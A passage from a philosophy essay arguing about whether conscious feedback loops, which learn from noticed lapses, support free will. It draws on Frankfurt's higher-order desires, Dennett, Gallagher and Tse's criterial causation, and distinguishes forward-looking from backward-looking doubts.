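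People can also know what they decided but be wrong about why. Mudrik and colleagues imagine a voter who changes her mind in the polling booth, partly because of where the candidates' names appear on the ballot. She knows whom she voted for, but unless she learns about this effect, reflecting on her vote won't protect her from it next time. So the information the loop requires depends on the fault it has to correct.

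Christoph Lumer is more optimistic about such influences in *Unconscious Motives and Actions* (2019). He argues that priming may bring an option to mind or slightly distort its appeal, but that people still evaluate the option consciously before deciding and would probably notice and correct a strong distortion of their values. That seems right for a sudden temptation to commit a crime, but it doesn't help much with the ballot paper, where a distortion too slight to seem strange can decide a close vote.

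### Whose evaluation?

The evaluation in the loop has to be the person's own, and this is harder to define than the other requirements. Suppose a smoker has decided to quit but lights a cigarette without thinking, notices, and enjoys it. The pleasure strengthens the habit even though he disapproves of it. The loop makes him smoke more if r stands for the pleasure, but helps him stop if r stands for his disapproval.

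In the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's terms, the smoker has a first-order desire for a cigarette and a second-order desire not to want one. Wittmann, Montemayor and Dorato (2025), in *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, build an account of free will on this distinction. They treat a choice as an event at a particular time, and free will as a disposition that a person develops over years by learning to regulate immediate desires. Their scale runs from a heroin addict who urgently needs the next dose to an experienced meditator who notices impulses and can let them pass.

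On this view, both freedom and the feedback loop come in degrees. People differ in what proportion of their lapses they notice, how long they retain what they learn from them, and how far their considered judgement shapes their habits. Wittmann and colleagues cite research linking mindfulness to better impulse control. Much of it is correlational, however, and people who can meditate for an hour a day may have had unusual self-control to begin with.

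### Unconscious causes on every pass

A sceptic could accept all six conditions and still object that unconscious processes made the man snap, made him aware of it, and kept him quiet the next time. Repeating the loop, the sceptic would say, only adds more unconscious causes.

Gallagher answers that we should not look for free will in intervals of 150 to 350 ms. The man who met the snake decides to carry on to the accident about three seconds after the movement in the grass, and a Libet-style recording might show his brain preparing the next step a third of a second earlier. But by then he has seen that the snake is harmless, and he still wants to help the driver, so conscious events are among the causes of the unconscious preparation. If the snake had looked poisonous, his brain would probably have been preparing something else.

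A loop is useful to this discussion mainly because it would let awareness from one pass influence the unconscious brain activity that begins the next. This doesn't help with the first pass, which has no earlier awareness to influence it, and it fails for every pass if awareness merely accompanies the process that causes the next pass. An experiment that varies only awareness is therefore important, because it would test whether awareness itself has an effect.

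Daniel Dennett also thinks free will is spread out over time. In *Freedom Evolves*, he wrote, "You are not out of the loop, you are the loop." But he doesn't think the feedback has to be conscious, and he accused Gallagher of old-fashioned dualism for suggesting that conscious feedback escapes determinism. Gallagher rejects the accusation. I think Dennett is right that the loop can work without consciousness escaping determinism. In the toy model, the bias is completely deterministic, but awareness still makes a difference because changing a(n) from 1 to 0 changes everything after it.

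Wittmann and colleagues borrow a related idea, criterial causation, from the neuroscientist Peter Tse. People can't change the causes of what they are doing now, but they can set the criteria that their brains will apply to later events. For Tse, free will is "fundamentally about the future". Someone who decides impulsively, sees a poor result and adjusts the criteria will respond differently to the next similar event, even if that response is automatic. This resembles the self-programming that Slors describes, except that here the person revises the program after seeing its results.

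### Control without ultimate authorship

If a second-order desire has to govern the smoker's craving, a third-order desire may have to govern that one, and so on forever. Wittmann and colleagues reply with the example of a parent who wants both to play with the children and to attend a workshop abroad. While weighing the two, the parent discovers which desire to strengthen to become the kind of person he or she wants to be. This describes how deliberation feels and shows that people can stop after a step or two. But it doesn't answer the regress objection, because it doesn't explain why the parent wants to be that kind of person.

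Balaguer distinguishes two kinds of doubt about free will, which the discussion so far has mixed together. Forward-looking doubts are about whether conscious decisions affect action, while backward-looking doubts are about whether earlier events settled those decisions. A loop that met the six conditions would answer a forward-looking doubt, because what the man became aware of would change what he did, in the direction he wanted.

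It would not address the backward-looking one. In the toy model, somebody or something has to supply the starting bias, the rate of fading, the strength of learning and, above all, the evaluation. The man didn't choose to mind hurting a colleague. Perhaps he learned it from his parents. He may revise his values later, when he notices what they lead him to do, but he'll judge them by other values he already has. If he traces those back far enough, he will reach some he did not choose.

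People have control without authorship of this kind in other parts of life. Nobody invents their first language or chooses which one to learn, and children absorb its grammar with hardly any awareness of the rules. Speakers can still say what they mean, notice when they have said it badly, and say it better next time. Compatibilists have long disagreed with sceptics such as Pereboom and Caruso about whether a person must also be the ultimate source of his values to deserve blame, and a feedback loop does not settle that dispute.
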